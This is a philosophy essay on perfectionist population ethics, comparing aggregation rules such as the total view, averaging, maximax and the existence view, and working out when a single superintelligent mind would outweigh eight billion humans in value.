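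We can compare a world with one great composer to a world with a thousand equally great ones. In the table below, music and mathematics each have a threshold of 90 and are each worth 1, and everyone's level comes entirely from their main field.

| World | Total view | Maximax | Existence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One composer at 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| A thousand composers at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 1 |
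| One composer at 110 | 110 | 110 | 1 |
| 999 composers and one mathematician, all at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 2 |

On the total view, a thousand composers are a thousand times as good as one, while on maximax and the existence view they are no better. These last two views agree here only because the composers are equals. If the lone composer's excellence rises to 110, maximax ranks the lone composer's world higher, while the existence view still ranks the two worlds equally. If instead one of the thousand becomes a mathematician, the existence view ranks the larger world higher, while the ranking on maximax doesn't change.

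Haji notes that Hurka mentions the option of keeping a purely perfectionist theory and looking for an aggregation rule that has no disturbing implications for action. The existence view might seem promising because it doesn't treat the person at the top as more important than everyone else. On this view, if a second mathematician can do the same work, it doesn't matter which of the two does it.

The existence view still has disturbing implications. If there are fifty kinds of supreme good, fifty people or fewer could realise all of them, and a world with only those people would be as good as a world with eight billion. If deep friendship is one of the fifty, a world in which two people are friends and everyone else is lonely contains all the friendship that counts. So the view needs either to be only part of a theory or to exclude goods like friendship, which seem to matter again for every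 person who has them.

### Picasso and Braque

Parfit suggests that losing one of the best things in life can make an outcome worse, even if the people affected gain a great deal overall. In his second paradox, Mozart's music disappears in the first redistribution and Haydn's in the next, followed by Venice and then Verona. The people who lose Mozart may be only slightly worse off, because they hear many more performances of Haydn, but we might still think the world shouldn't lose Mozart.

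Parfit's view could be a claim about existence or about lexical priority. He says that part of our worry about overpopulation is that the kinds of experience and activity that do most to make life worth living will disappear from the world. That sounds like a concern about existence. But when he considers objections, he thinks he has to defend lexical priority, the view that what is best has more value than *any* amount of what is nearly as good.

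The two claims give different results if Mozart's music survives but performances fall from a million a year to ten, while everyone hears a great deal more Haydn. On the existence view, the world has lost nothing of the greatest importance. If hearing Mozart has lexical priority over hearing Haydn, no amount of Haydn could make up for the loss. The claims also differ about Venkatesh's irritated geniuses. If the best things have lexical priority and we add them up, doubling the number of geniuses makes the world better even if they are all in pain. On the existence view, doubling their number makes the world better only if the larger population realises some new good.

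The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to lexical priority that a Picasso is hardly infinitely better than a Braque. Parfit raises much the same difficulty himself. Cardinal Newman could believe that no amount of pain is as bad as the smallest sin because pain and sin are so different. Mozart and muzak may also seem completely different, but between them come Haydn, music not far below Haydn, and so on, without any obvious gap.

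One reply is that lexical priority doesn't require infinite value, a distinction Nebel (2022) explains in *Totalism without Repugnance*. If a good is infinitely valuable, any chance of getting it has infinite expected value, so a 1 per cent chance is no worse than a 99 per cent chance. With lexical priority, we can still prefer the better chance. In the standard version Nebel describes, each life gets one number for important goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and another for trivial ones, such as mild sensory pleasures. We total each kind separately and compare the trivial totals only if the important ones are equal. Ten lives at 5 for important goods and 20 for trivial ones have totals of 50 and 200. A million lives at 0 and 30 have totals of 0 and 30 million, and they make the worse world because their important total is lower. Nebel's subject is well-being, but the same arithmetic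 works for excellence. Lexical priority doesn't require the existence view either, because twenty of the better lives would count twice as much as ten.

Nebel has a good reason to consider the goods themselves and not just the numbers. Enough very short, oyster-like lives with mild pleasures might be better than a given number of very long lives of the same kind, and nobody finds that repugnant. If we object only when the outweighed lives are excellent, our objection must have something to do with what excellent lives contain.

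But this doesn't make it any easier to class Picasso as important and Braque as trivial. Nebel also thinks the standard version is too extreme. If we apply it to risky choices by comparing expected totals, an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of an important good outweighs any gain in trivial goods, however large and certain.

We could instead say that *some* number of great experiences can't be outweighed, while allowing that one can. Perhaps ten Braques are better than one Picasso, but no number of Braques is better than a thousand Picassos. This sounds much more reasonable, but it only works if the value of an experience depends on how many others there are. If it doesn't, and ten Braques are better than one Picasso, we can repeat the comparison a thousand times, and ten thousand Braques are better than a thousand Picassos. So someone who thinks that each experience's value is independent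 of the others, and that no number of Braques is better than a thousand Picassos, must also think that no number of Braques is better than one Picasso.

The existence view implies that kind of dependence. It can also treat Picasso and Braque as equals if both are above the threshold for painting. But then some other pair of painters will be on opposite sides of the threshold, and only the better one will make any difference.

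### Thresholds and kinds

With the threshold at 90, a world whose best composer is at 89.9 has no great music, but an improvement of 0.1 would give it all the great music that counts. Once somebody has reached 90, there is no further reason to reach 110. Perfectionists who think people should always aim higher will be unhappy with that.

Some achievements have a natural threshold. A theorem, for example, is either proved or not. Nebel suggests that we might care most about whether lives are meaningful or autonomous enough, although both come in degrees. In his theory each such life would count, whereas on the existence view one is enough. A natural threshold is harder to find in painting or music. It can't simply be the best that a world has left, as Parfit sees. He imagines that the best thing left is a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*. Losing it and having only an even worse performance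 wouldn't be a tragedy that outweighed great benefits to the worst-off.

We could make the jump smaller by putting a threshold at each whole number, with each adding 1. The value of a world is then the best level reached in music, plus the best level reached in mathematics, and so on for the other kinds. The composer at 110 makes a better world than the composer at 100, and the world with a mathematician is worth 200. This is maximax applied separately to each kind of good. It seems to me more plausible than ordinary maximax, since a mathematician at 99 no longer counts for nothing because of a composer at 100. But without a high threshold, many minor goods can together outweigh a great one. Fifty minor crafts, each practised at level 3, are together worth 150, more than the great composer.

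How we divide goods into kinds matters even more. Suppose the composers at level 100 each write fifty great works. If music is one kind of good, a thousand composers are no better than one. If each composer's style is a separate kind, they are a thousand times as good. If each work is a separate kind, their world is worth 50,000 and the lone composer's is worth 50, the same ratio as on the total view. So the existence view differs from the total view here only if we don't divide goods too finely.

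Parfit's examples divide the greatest goods fairly finely, since he treats Mozart's music and Haydn's as separate losses, and likewise Venice and Verona. We might say that two works belong to the same kind if losing one would be no great loss as long as we kept the other. That probably matches how people think about museums and libraries, but it relies on the judgements about loss that the theory was supposed to explain. It also leaves open how long the list should be, and whether it should include goods that only a superintelligence could realise.

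### Once, or for as long as possible?

We also have to decide whether a supreme good must go on existing. If it only has to exist at some time, burning every score and recording of Mozart's music tomorrow would not make the world any worse, because the world would still have contained that music. Human extinction would matter only if it prevented someone from realising a new supreme good. This view is almost as bad as the version of maximax on which no achievement counts unless it surpasses Newton's.

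Parfit writes about goods being lost and disappearing, so he seems to want them to last. We could count the supreme goods that exist in each century and then add up the totals. Suppose that in one history people realise ten supreme goods in a single century and then die out, while in another they realise only two but keep them for ten centuries. The first history is better by ten to two if existing once is enough, but the second is better by twenty to ten if we count by centuries. Unlike the time-slice versions of averaging and maximax, this rule doesn't favour a long history of mediocrity, because a century in which nobody reaches any threshold adds nothing.

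But not all goods can last in the same way. Great music lasts as long as there are scores and people who can play them and listen with understanding. Knowledge lasts as long as somebody has it. An achievement such as the first ascent of Everest is an event, which people can remember but can't keep going. A perfectionist who wants goods to last therefore has to treat achievements differently, or say that people's ability to achieve things should last instead.

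Johann Frick makes a structurally similar claim about humanity in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just as a means. He thinks this value gives us reason to sustain humanity, but not to create as many people as possible. Similarly, someone who values a language wants it to survive, but doesn't think it would be twice as valuable with twice as many speakers.

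This fits the case of the last few rhinos, whose importance comes mainly from the survival of their species, better than Hurka's rule does. It also explains why extinction would be bad even if humans had already realised every supreme good. It doesn't require deciding where greatness begins, because humanity can have final value even in a century without great composers.

Frick's claim isn't a full aggregation rule, though. Ten thousand people could keep humanity going, and we couldn't work out from humanity's final value alone whether eight billion would be better, or whether the ten thousand should spend their time on mathematics. Someone who accepts the claim can still hold almost any of the views about how to add up excellence, but would have another reason not to let humanity die out.

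### Any number of hells

Lexical priority leads to a different problem when some lives are bad. Ordinary positive numbers have the Archimedean property: a small one added to itself enough times exceeds any larger one. Rankings with lexical priority lack this property, so philosophers call them non-Archimedean. These rankings were meant to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but some of them imply the *Repugnant Elitist Conclusion*, which says that enough superb lives make a world better than one with nobody in it, no matter how many other people have hellish lives.

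The argument is about well-being, and it starts from the claim that some number of superb lives is better than any number of barely good ones. Let that number be a hundred, and imagine a world that contains a hundred superb lives and a trillion people who are in agony from birth to death. We can show in four steps that this world is good:

1. Some much larger number of lives that are only slightly bad would be worse than the trillion lives of agony.
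2. Enough barely good lives would outweigh those slightly bad lives, so that together they would make a good world.
3. The hundred superb lives are better than all those barely good lives. So if we replace the barely good lives with the superb ones, the world is still good.
4. The trillion lives of agony are less bad than the slightly bad lives. So if we replace the slightly bad lives with the lives of agony, the world is again still good.

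The same steps work for any other number of hellish lives. Both replacements assume that "better than" is transitive and that people unaffected by a change make no difference to whether it is an improvement.

We could reject the first step by giving extreme suffering lexical priority as well, so that no number of slightly bad lives would be worse than a trillion lives of agony. Many people will find this attractive, but it faces the same problem as Picasso and Braque. Imagine a long series of painful lives, from agony down to barely noticeable pain, in which each life is half a second shorter than the one before or has very slightly milder pain. Somewhere in the series, there must be a life so bad that no number of lives at the next level could be worse, although the two levels barely differ. And if we keep the other assumptions, a world with one superb life and any number of slightly bad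 ones still can't be a bad world.

We could instead reject the second step, and deny that barely good lives can always outweigh slightly bad ones. If we repeat the comparison as we did with the paintings, this implies that no number of barely good lives can outweigh even one slightly bad life. Perfectionists who think little of muzak and potatoes may accept this. But if each barely good life makes the world better, it's hard to see why a billion billion of them couldn't make up for one slightly bad life.

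This argument doesn't apply to the existence view, because the assumption about unaffected people is false on that view. Whether adding a composer improves the world depends on whether another already exists, even if the two never meet. But a pure version of the view still implies the elitist conclusion, as does any other ranking that counts only excellence. If suffering never lowers the value of a world, a world with a Bach and a trillion people in agony is as good as a world with only a Bach.

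So a perfectionist has to give suffering some weight, and on the existence view, enough suffering can outweigh the supreme goods. If there are fifty of these goods and each is worth 100, they can never add more than 5,000. But suppose each planet in a universe contains all fifty goods and a little suffering worth -1. Each further planet adds suffering but no more value from the goods, so a universe with 5,001 of these planets is worse than nothing, even though any one of them on its own would be worth 4,999. Counting the goods again on every planet would avoid this, but then the second planet's Mozart would count as much as the first's.

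## Which rules let one superintelligent mind outweigh all humans?

In our worked case, one human is at level 100 and the other 7,999,999,999 are at level 10. The mind's level, M, is the only unknown, so for most rules we can calculate how high M has to be for the mind to outweigh the humans. The answer depends on whether we are asking about replacement, removal or transfer, and on whether the dead count, though we can leave them out at first.

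### The mind alone or the humans alone

In replacement, the mind's world contains a single life, so its sum, average, maximum and discounted sum under geometrism all equal M. Under each of these rules, the mind outweighs the humans only if M exceeds the value that rule gives their world.

On the total view, M has to exceed 80,000,000,090. On the average view, it only has to be just over 10, so the mind doesn't need to be superintelligent. A world containing only a carpenter at level 11 would be better than a world of eight billion people that included a Newton. Under maximax and leximax, M has to exceed 100. If we add up the best three lives, M has to exceed 120, and if we add up the best hundred, it has to exceed 1,090.

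If we square the levels before adding them, the humans' world is worth 800,000,009,900 and the mind's is worth M², so M has to exceed about 894,000. A mind at level 900,000 would outweigh the humans even though their total excellence is about 89,000 times its own.

Under geometrism, the best human contributes 100 and the others contribute 10/r, 10/r² and so on. With this many people, the others' contributions add up to almost exactly 10/(r − 1), unless r is extremely close to 1. M therefore has to exceed 10,100 if r is 1.001, but only 200 if r is 1.1 and 120 if r is 1.5. The threshold gets close to the total view's only if r is so near 1 that the eight-billionth life keeps most of its weight. If r is 1.00000000001, M has to exceed about 77 billion.

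Hurka's rule multiplies the average level by f(n), which for one life is close to 1/α. If α is a million, eight billion lives raise f to its ceiling of 1. The humans' average of 10 then has a million times as much weight as the mind's level, M, so M has to exceed about ten million. More generally, the threshold for M is about 10α whenever α is far below the population, so the theorist sets it by choosing α. Spears and Stefánsson needed an α of at least 2.35 trillion for one happy professor to improve a splendid world. With that α, M has to exceed about 79.9 billion, and Hurka's rule protects the humans almost as much as summing does.

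The bar for outweighing humanity therefore ranges from level 10 to level 80 billion, depending on the rule, even though every rule starts from the same levels of excellence. Rules that limit the total value of many modest lives have low bars for the same reason that they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If a trillion lives at level 1 can't add up to much, eight billion lives at level 10 can't either. But a rule can lower the bar without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Squaring the levels before adding them lowers the bar to 894,000 and still leads to that conclusion.

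### Four kinds of good

On the existence view, no value of M is high enough by itself, because what matters is which supreme goods each side realises. Suppose there are four, each worth 1: great poetry, great mathematics, deep friendship, and an understanding of all the sciences at once, which no human brain could hold. The human at level 100 is Goethe, and at least two of the others are close friends, though their lives are only at level 10 overall. The mind realises every one of these goods except friendship, because it is alone in its world.

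| Supreme good | Humans alone | Mind alone | Mind and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great poetry | yes | yes | yes |
| Great mathematics | no | yes | yes |
| Deep friendship | yes | no | yes |
| Understanding of all the sciences | no | yes | yes |
| Value | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The mind's world is better than the humans' by 3 to 2, and it would be no better if M rose from a thousand to a trillion. But small changes to the list can reverse the result. If the mind's poetry is only competent, the two worlds tie. If friendship is worth 3 and the other goods 1 each, the humans' world is better by 4 to 3. Someone who thinks nothing a lone being does can make up for the lack of friendship could give friendship lexical priority, and the humans' world would then be better however long the rest of the list was.

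The result depends heavily on the fourth good. If the list contains only goods that humans can recognise from their own lives, the mind realises two of three and ties with the humans. If it contains fifty forms of understanding that only a superintelligence could have, the mind easily outscores them. So the dispute about M becomes a dispute about what belongs on the list, which we can't settle any more precisely.

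### What the humans add when the mind exists anyway

In the removal case, the humans add 80,000,000,090 on the total view, whatever M is. They also add value if we square the levels. Under geometrism, the mind takes first place and every human moves down by one, so with r at 1.001 the humans add 10,100/1.001, or about 10,090. Under leximax, the two worlds tie on their best life. The world with humans then wins because it has a second-best life, at 100, and the other world has none.

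Maximax favours neither world. Once M is above 100, the world's value equals the mind's level, with or without the humans. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that Parfit appears to rely on maximax at the end of *Reasons and Persons*, where he says perfectionists have reason to prevent extinction because the highest achievements would come in future centuries. If that is the reason, it supports human survival only as long as humans, or beings who depend on us, will produce those achievements. It gives us no reason to survive alongside a mind that will produce greater ones without us.

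On the average view, the humans make the world worse whenever M exceeds their average. If M is a trillion, the average is about 135 with the humans and a trillion without them. Hurka's separate constraints might forbid killing anybody to raise the average, but the average view still implies that the world would be better if the humans had never existed.

That result assumes that every kind of mind goes into one average. For human-nature perfectionism, Mogensen instead assumes that we first combine excellence within each species, and notes that Hurka sets aside how to combine different species into one evaluation. We could, for example, average each kind of mind separately and then add the averages. The world with only the superintelligent mind is then worth M and the shared world is worth M + 10, so the humans make the world better, but all eight billion together add only as much as one ordinary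 person would.

Hurka's rule gives different results depending on α. When α is a million and the mind outweighs the humans, the world almost always has more value without them. Replacement requires M to exceed about 10,000,005, and removal requires it to exceed about 10,001,255. When α is 2.35 trillion, the mind outweighs the humans at 79.9 billion, but their presence continues to improve the world until M reaches about 47 trillion. With an α that high, the value of adding lives is far from levelling off at eight billion, so adding lives far below the average can still make the world better.

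On the existence view, the humans in our example add friendship, which raises the value from 3 to 4. Two friends would be enough for that, so the other 7,999,999,998 people, including Goethe, add nothing. On the single-peak view, humans count for slightly more. Suppose there are a thousand great theorems, and the first proof of each is worth 100 and a later independent proof is worth 1. Humans on their own would prove 600 of them, worth 60,000, while the mind proves all thousand, worth 100,000. If the mind always proves each theorem first, the humans' 600 proofs add only 600 to the shared world. Their mathematics loses 99 per cent of its value because of the mind, even if they have never met it.

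These comparisons assume that the mind loses nothing by sharing a world with humans. If M is a trillion, the humans increase the sum by 8 per cent but geometrism's total by only about one part in a hundred million. So under geometrism, if the energy that keeps humanity alive could instead raise the mind's level by 10,100, it would be better to give the mind the energy and have no humans. Under leximax, any gain to the mind would be enough. A rule that always ranks the world with humans higher when the mind loses nothing may therefore give humans little protection when resources are limited.

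### Moving resources to the mind

In the transfer case, suppose every human falls by one level and the mind is already above 100. On the total view, the humans together lose eight billion units, so the change is an improvement only if the mind gains more than that. The average view gives the same answer because the number of lives doesn't change, and so does Hurka's rule, whatever α is.

An averager can therefore object to taking a little from the humans but not to their absence. If M is a trillion, taking one unit from each person and wasting it lowers the average from about 135 to 134. Having no humans at all raises it to a trillion.

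Geometrism protects the humans much less. With r at 1.001, everyone below first place has a combined weight of 1,000, so a gain of 1,001 units for the mind outweighs a loss of one unit for each of eight billion people. Losses in the lowest ranks count even less. If ten thousand humans keep what they have and all the others drop to zero, the total falls by less than half a unit. Under maximax and leximax, any gain for the mind, however small, outweighs any loss to the humans.

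If we square the levels, a gain of a given size counts for more the higher the mind's level already is. The humans' loss comes to about 152 billion. A mind at 894,000 would need to gain about 81,000 units to make up for that loss, but a mind at a trillion would need less than a tenth of a unit. A perfectionist might accept extra weight for greatness because of cases like the music teacher's, in which the master is at 90 and the beginner at 10, without expecting this result.

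Whether such trades would arise depends on what the mind could do with the resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls beings who can realise extraordinarily good lives or have unusually great needs "super-beneficiaries", to avoid the pejorative "utility monster". It warns that humans could lose out to digital minds of this kind even if nobody violates anyone's rights, since these minds could have stronger moral claims to state aid and scarce natural resources. Humans could lose out in the same way if we ought to put resources where they produce the most excellence.

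Much then depends on whether the mind gets diminishing returns from resources, a distinction Barta (2021) uses in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* to help classify monsters. A monster whose returns stay constant and higher than everybody else's always has first claim on the next unit of resources, while one whose returns diminish has first claim only until that unit would do as much good elsewhere.

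For example, suppose each human now has one share of resources, and that a human with x shares reaches level 10√x, while the mind would reach 1,000,000√x. (We can ignore the human at 100.) The first share raises the mind's level a hundred thousand times as much as a human's. But because returns diminish, the sum is highest when the humans keep four ninths of the resources. They fall from level 10 to about 6.7, and the mind reaches about 67 billion. Under geometrism with r at 1.001, the humans should keep only about one twenty-millionth of the resources. They should keep nothing under maximax, or if we square the levels, because squaring exactly cancels the diminishing returns.

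The three comparisons differ most clearly under a rule that favours the worst-off lives. Asheim and Zuber's rule works like geometrism in reverse, so the lowest life has full weight, the next lowest is divided by r, and so on. With r at 1.001, the mind would have to gain an amount with more than three million digits to make up for one unit lost by every human. Yet in replacement the mind outweighs the humans if M is above 10,010, because when it exists alone it is also the worst-off life and has full weight. In a shared world it is the best-off life and adds almost nothing, so the mind alone is also better than the mind with the humans. Strong priority for modest lives therefore protects them while they exist, but does little to show that their existence makes the world better.

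### When the dead count

If we follow Sider and count everyone who ever exists, both worlds include about a hundred billion dead people. Counting them makes no difference on the total view, but it changes the average view's verdict.

Suppose the past lives averaged level 10, and either eight billion more people will be born or the mind will exist instead. If all the new people would be at level 10, their births would leave the average at 10, so M need only exceed 10. If one of them would instead be at 100, as in our worked case, M must exceed about 93.

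If the past lives were at level 4, the eight billion births would raise the average to about 4.44. The mind, as a single life, would have to be at a level of about 44.4 billion to raise the average of a hundred billion lives by as much. If the past lives were at level 15, the births would lower the average to about 14.6. A mind that never learned or achieved anything would then be better than eight billion people at level 10, because it would hardly lower the average.

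With a large enough background, averaging behaves like summing above a neutral level equal to the background's average. A hundred billion lives at level 4 aren't quite enough for this. If they were, the bar would be about 48 billion, since each of the eight billion new people is 6 above the neutral level. If an averager also counts the 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals in Tarsney and Thomas's cautious estimate, all at level zero, the bar is only about 6,000 units below the total view's 80 billion.

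Counting only the future doesn't help much. Tarsney and Thomas note that most of our choices will hardly affect wild animals over the next century, and they estimate that perhaps 10¹³ wild mammals will live in that period. If these exist whether or not the mind replaces us, and are at level zero, M has to exceed about 79.9 billion. So averaging over all animals protects humans nearly as much as summing does, but averaging over humans and superintelligences alone may barely protect humans.

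Past lives also matter under the two compromise rules. With r at 1.001, past lives at level 10 already fill every place in the ranking that has any real weight, so eight billion more ordinary lives add no noticeable value. The bar for replacing future births drops from 10,100 to 100, the same as under maximax. If the past lives were at level 4, the new people would outrank them, and the bar would be 6,100. With Hurka's rule and α at a million, the population is already large enough that the bars are the same as for averaging, about 93 and 44.4 billion. With α at 2.35 trillion and past lives at level 10, the bar is still about 78 billion.

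So far the mind has replaced only people who have not been born. If it replaces people who are already alive, they still count in the timeless average, but with shorter lives. Suppose each of the eight billion people alive loses five units of excellence by dying early. The mind then has to make up for a loss of 40 billion units on top of whatever it needed before. If everybody, past, present and future, would otherwise have been at level 10, the level the mind needs rises from 10 to 40,000,000,010.

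Tarsney and Thomas similarly calculate the largest loss to the present generation that an averager should accept to bring new people into existence. For a single new life, the formula simplifies to M minus the average of everyone else. So an averager would let a mind at level 11 replace every future human, but to create it would accept a total loss of no more than one unit, shared among everyone now alive. This fits the common view that killing people is much worse than not creating them. But this protection for people now alive disappears if M is large enough, and it relies on summing within lives. An averager who also averages within each life has to count early deaths as no loss if people would have gone on achieving at the same rate.

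### The Monstrous Conclusion

The problem remains even if the humans are better off than in our chart, where most of them are only at level 10. In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa (2024) asks us to imagine a hundred billion people who all have excellent lives, with great pleasures, deep understanding and close relationships, and without pain or malice. The Monstrous Conclusion is that for this population, or any other, there is a better one that consists of a single individual, the Monster.

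If all hundred billion people are at level 100, the Monster's level must exceed ten trillion on the total view, about a hundred million on Hurka's rule with α at a million, 100,100 under geometrism with r at 1.001, and 100 on the average view or maximax. The conclusion requires only that these thresholds be finite, and they all are. Stroppa examines the main theories of population ethics one at a time and argues that total, average and combined views all imply the conclusion. So do views with a neutral level, because they subtract something from each life but don't limit how much one life can contribute.

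Stroppa also argues that it follows from views on which making people better off matters more than adding people, since the Monster could be someone from the original population. The human at level 100 could become the superintelligence. None of the rules in our worked case would treat that differently, because they don't depend on who is at which level.

Unlike in Nozick's example, the Monster here takes nothing from anybody. Nobody suffers, and a world with one inhabitant has no inequality. If we still find it hard to believe that the Monster's world is better, the reason can't be that somebody is harmed or treated unfairly. We may think a world should have many good lives in it, which none of these rules directly measures.

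Lee (2025), in *The Utility Monster*, makes a stronger claim than Stroppa, whose argument is about particular theories and leaves room for others. Lee defines the monster as an individual with more welfare goods than a whole population of excellent human lives, and argues that anyone who denies that some such monster would make a better world on its own must give up at least one of several other plausible premises. If that is right, we shouldn't expect any theory to avoid the conclusion while keeping all of those premises.

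Stroppa assumes that there is no highest possible level of welfare. If there were one, some populations would be too good for any single individual to outweigh on the total view. In our worked case, a maximum below 80 billion would prevent the superintelligent mind from outweighing the humans if perfectionists sum excellence. If they average it, the maximum would have to be 10 or lower.

The other way out is to limit how much a life *contributes*, however excellent it is. Stroppa calls the version for welfare Asymptotic Prioritarianism, and one formula with the right shape is

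w(p) = p / (1 + p/C).

This is almost equal to p when p is far below C, but it never reaches C. With C at 1,000, a life at level 10 contributes about 9.9, so 101 ordinary people outweigh any mind that could ever exist. With C at a trillion, the mind outweighs our eight billion humans once M is above about 87 billion, although it could never outweigh slightly more than a hundred billion of them. Both versions avoid the Monstrous Conclusion, because both imply that some populations are too large for any single mind to outweigh. But a mind could outweigh eight billion humans if C is above about 80 billion, and avoiding the Monstrous Conclusion doesn't require C to be lower than that.

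The drawback is that, beyond some point, further greatness hardly matters. With C at 1,000, once M is above about 1.02 million, no achievement by the mind could add as much as one carpenter's rise from level 10 to 11. Stroppa admits that this is counterintuitive but argues that something like it is unavoidable. We can start with a population that some monster outweighs and make small improvements to one person at a time, each paired with an enormous improvement to the monster, until no monster could outweigh the population. Since the monster outweighs the population at the start but not at the end, at least one of the small improvements must count for as much as the enormous one made with it.

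Like the cap that Spears and Stefánsson mention, this limit is harder to accept for excellence than for welfare. The cap must also be combined with the right rule for aggregating lives. If we cap the contributions and average them, a mind at level 11 still outweighs our humans, because the cap barely affects levels that low. If we cap the contributions and sum them, we need even fewer modest lives to reach the Repugnant Conclusion.

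The existence view avoids the Monstrous Conclusion without a cap on excellence. If the list of supreme goods is finite and includes friendship, which a lone mind can't have, then a population that realises every good on the list is better than any lone mind, however excellent. Stroppa assumes that the Monster's world has more perfectionist goods than the population it replaces. That is true if we add up everybody's excellence, but not if some goods require two people. As with the cap, though, the mind could still outweigh actual humans, as it does in our example with four goods, where the humans realise only two.

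The monster doesn't have to be brilliant either. Stroppa points out that its life could be rather mundane if it lasted long enough and time spent at a given quality never lost value. Suppose a carpenter gains 10 units of excellence every 80 years, never improves and never dies. If we sum the excellence within a life, the carpenter would outweigh the humans in our worked case after just over 80 years on the average view, 800 years under maximax, 80,800 years under geometrism with r at 1.001, about 80 million years on Hurka's rule with α at a million, and 640 billion years on the total view.

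This seems a serious problem for maximax in particular, because nobody who admires Goethe and Newton for their greatness thinks they were less great than an 801-year-old carpenter. A defender of maximax should therefore measure the level of a life by its best work or its average rate of achievement, so that the carpenter never gets above 10. On either measure, M may be much lower than it seemed if the superintelligent mind's level is high only because it lasts for billions of years or runs a great many ordinary projects.

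### The verdicts in one table

The table leaves out the dead. The third column is about a mind that has already passed the threshold for replacement, and the last column gives the gain that mind needs if every human falls by one level.

| Rule | Replacement: M must exceed | Removal: better with or without the humans? | Transfer: the mind must gain more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 80,000,000,090 | With | 8 billion |
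| Sum of squared levels | about 894,000 | With | about 81,000 at that level, less as M rises |
| Average view | just over 10 | Without | 8 billion |
| Average × f(n), α = 1 million | about 10 million | Without, except just above the bar | 8 billion |
| Average × f(n), α = 2.35 trillion | about 79.9 billion | With, until M reaches about 47 trillion | 8 billion |
| Geometrism, r = 1.001 | 10,100 | With | 1,000 |
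| Maximax | 100 | No difference | 0 |
| Leximax | 100 | With | 0 |
| Existence view | No threshold; depends on which goods each side realises | With, if the humans realise a good that the mind doesn't | No amount is enough unless it realises a new good |

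## What could block the step from a greater mind to replacing humans?

The thresholds in that table assume that the mind's level, M, lies on the same scale as a carpenter's, and that the mind counts as one life. Even if both assumptions hold, the table only ranks worlds. So a perfectionist who dislikes its rankings could deny that we can measure the mind against us, question how we count minds, or accept that the mind's world would be better and still think it wrong to create it.

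### Is the mind on our scale?

For a human-nature perfectionist, a machine can come closest to our kind of excellence by developing its own nature. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could have a nature to fulfil in whatever sense humans do, perhaps one its creator intended. They think it could at least equal us in fulfilling its nature and probably go somewhat further, but they find it less clear what radically superhuman fulfilment would be.

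Suppose a life's level is the percentage of its own nature that it develops. The mind then can't score above 100, which the best human already reaches. On the total view, eleven ordinary people outweigh it, and under maximax it only ties with the best human. The average view still favours replacement, because 100 is far above the human average of just over 10, but by the same measure a thermostat that perfectly did the one thing it was built to do would also beat that average.

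Mogensen raises a similar problem with the Eloi, the small, dim descendants of humanity in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. If evolution has removed the higher faculties from their nature, the Eloi can fully develop that nature without using those faculties, so a human-nature perfectionist has nothing to regret. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. We could avoid this conclusion by saying that some natures are worth more than others when fully developed, but then a superintelligence's nature may be worth more than ours.

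*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) denies that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a common scale, because machines compute statistically while human intelligence grows out of bodies and societies. It compares machines to aeroplanes, which fly without replicating birds. But we can still compare an aeroplane's speed with a swift's, and an objective-goods perfectionist can compare two minds' understanding of a theorem in the same way. The paper is more persuasive when it argues that machines would not take part in social life as we do, even if their computing power matched ours. That could keep a machine's level of excellence low in friendship or politics, though hardly in number theory.

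Some goods may also be impossible to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives friendship and understanding as a possible example. If no amount of one equals any amount of the other, and the mind has far more understanding but no friends, then neither the mind's world nor the humans' world is better. This blocks the argument for replacement without showing that replacement would be a loss. In removal, though, the humans add friendship without reducing anyone's understanding, so a perfectionist who sums each good separately can say the world is better with them.

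### Must the mind be conscious?

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, but note that some theories don't require consciousness for moral status. A perfectionist might not require it for every excellence either. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account by Hurka and John Tasioulas on which achievement is valuable to the degree that it comes from exercising practical reason. A machine might exercise practical reason without being conscious. It's much harder to believe that it could be a friend or love music without feeling anything.

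*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still "largely hypothetical". It says that current AI systems could be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. A superintelligent mind might be very different, but we could easily remain unsure whether it is a moral patient.

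That uncertainty protects humans less than we might expect. If an unconscious mind would have no excellence and we maximise expected value, a 50 per cent chance that the mind is conscious only doubles the thresholds for replacement, to about 160 billion on the total view, 200 under maximax and just over 20 on the average view. Even if the chance is one in a thousand, the threshold is only about 10,000 on the average view and 100,000 under maximax.

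### When we know only that the mind is better

We might be confident that the mind surpasses every human but have no idea by how much. Under maximax, that is enough to favour replacement. It is also enough on the average view, because the average level of human excellence can't be higher than the best human's.

These results don't depend on the scale used to measure excellence. Suppose we replace every level p with φ(p), where φ is any function that gives a higher number to a more excellent life. If M is above every human level, then φ(M) is above every rescaled human level, and so above their maximum and their average.

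The total view is different. If the mind is at level 1,000,000 on our original scale, we can relabel the levels in four ways that all rank the lives in the same order:

| How we label the levels | Sum for the humans | The mind |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 80,000,000,090 | 1,000,000 |
| Squared | 800,000,009,900 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Logarithm to base 10 | 8,000,000,001 | 6 |
| Minus 10 | 90 | 999,990 |

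The humans win in the first and third rows, and the mind wins in the others. So anyone who sums excellence has to know how many times as excellent one life is as another, which requires knowing where zero is. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar problem for preferences. An agent's choices show only the relative strength of its own preferences, so comparing them with another agent's requires a further assumption. Hurka's rough criteria for knowledge and achievement don't supply such an assumption for excellence.

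Doubts about the size of M therefore matter mostly if we sum excellence, which sets one of the highest bars for replacement. To resist replacement under maximax, we would have to doubt that the mind surpasses the best human at all.

A ceiling on excellence could cast doubt on this step if some humans had already reached it. Moral virtue may have a ceiling, since nothing can do less wrong than the "impeccably sinless" digital mind that Shulman and Bostrom imagine. Knowledge of physics may have one too, if there is a most fundamental law to discover. But a plan can always have more sub-plans, and Shulman and Bostrom expect digital "super-achievers" to pursue ever more elaborate projects without getting bored. It would be surprising if Goethe or Newton had reached the limit of every excellence.

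### Does a copy count again?

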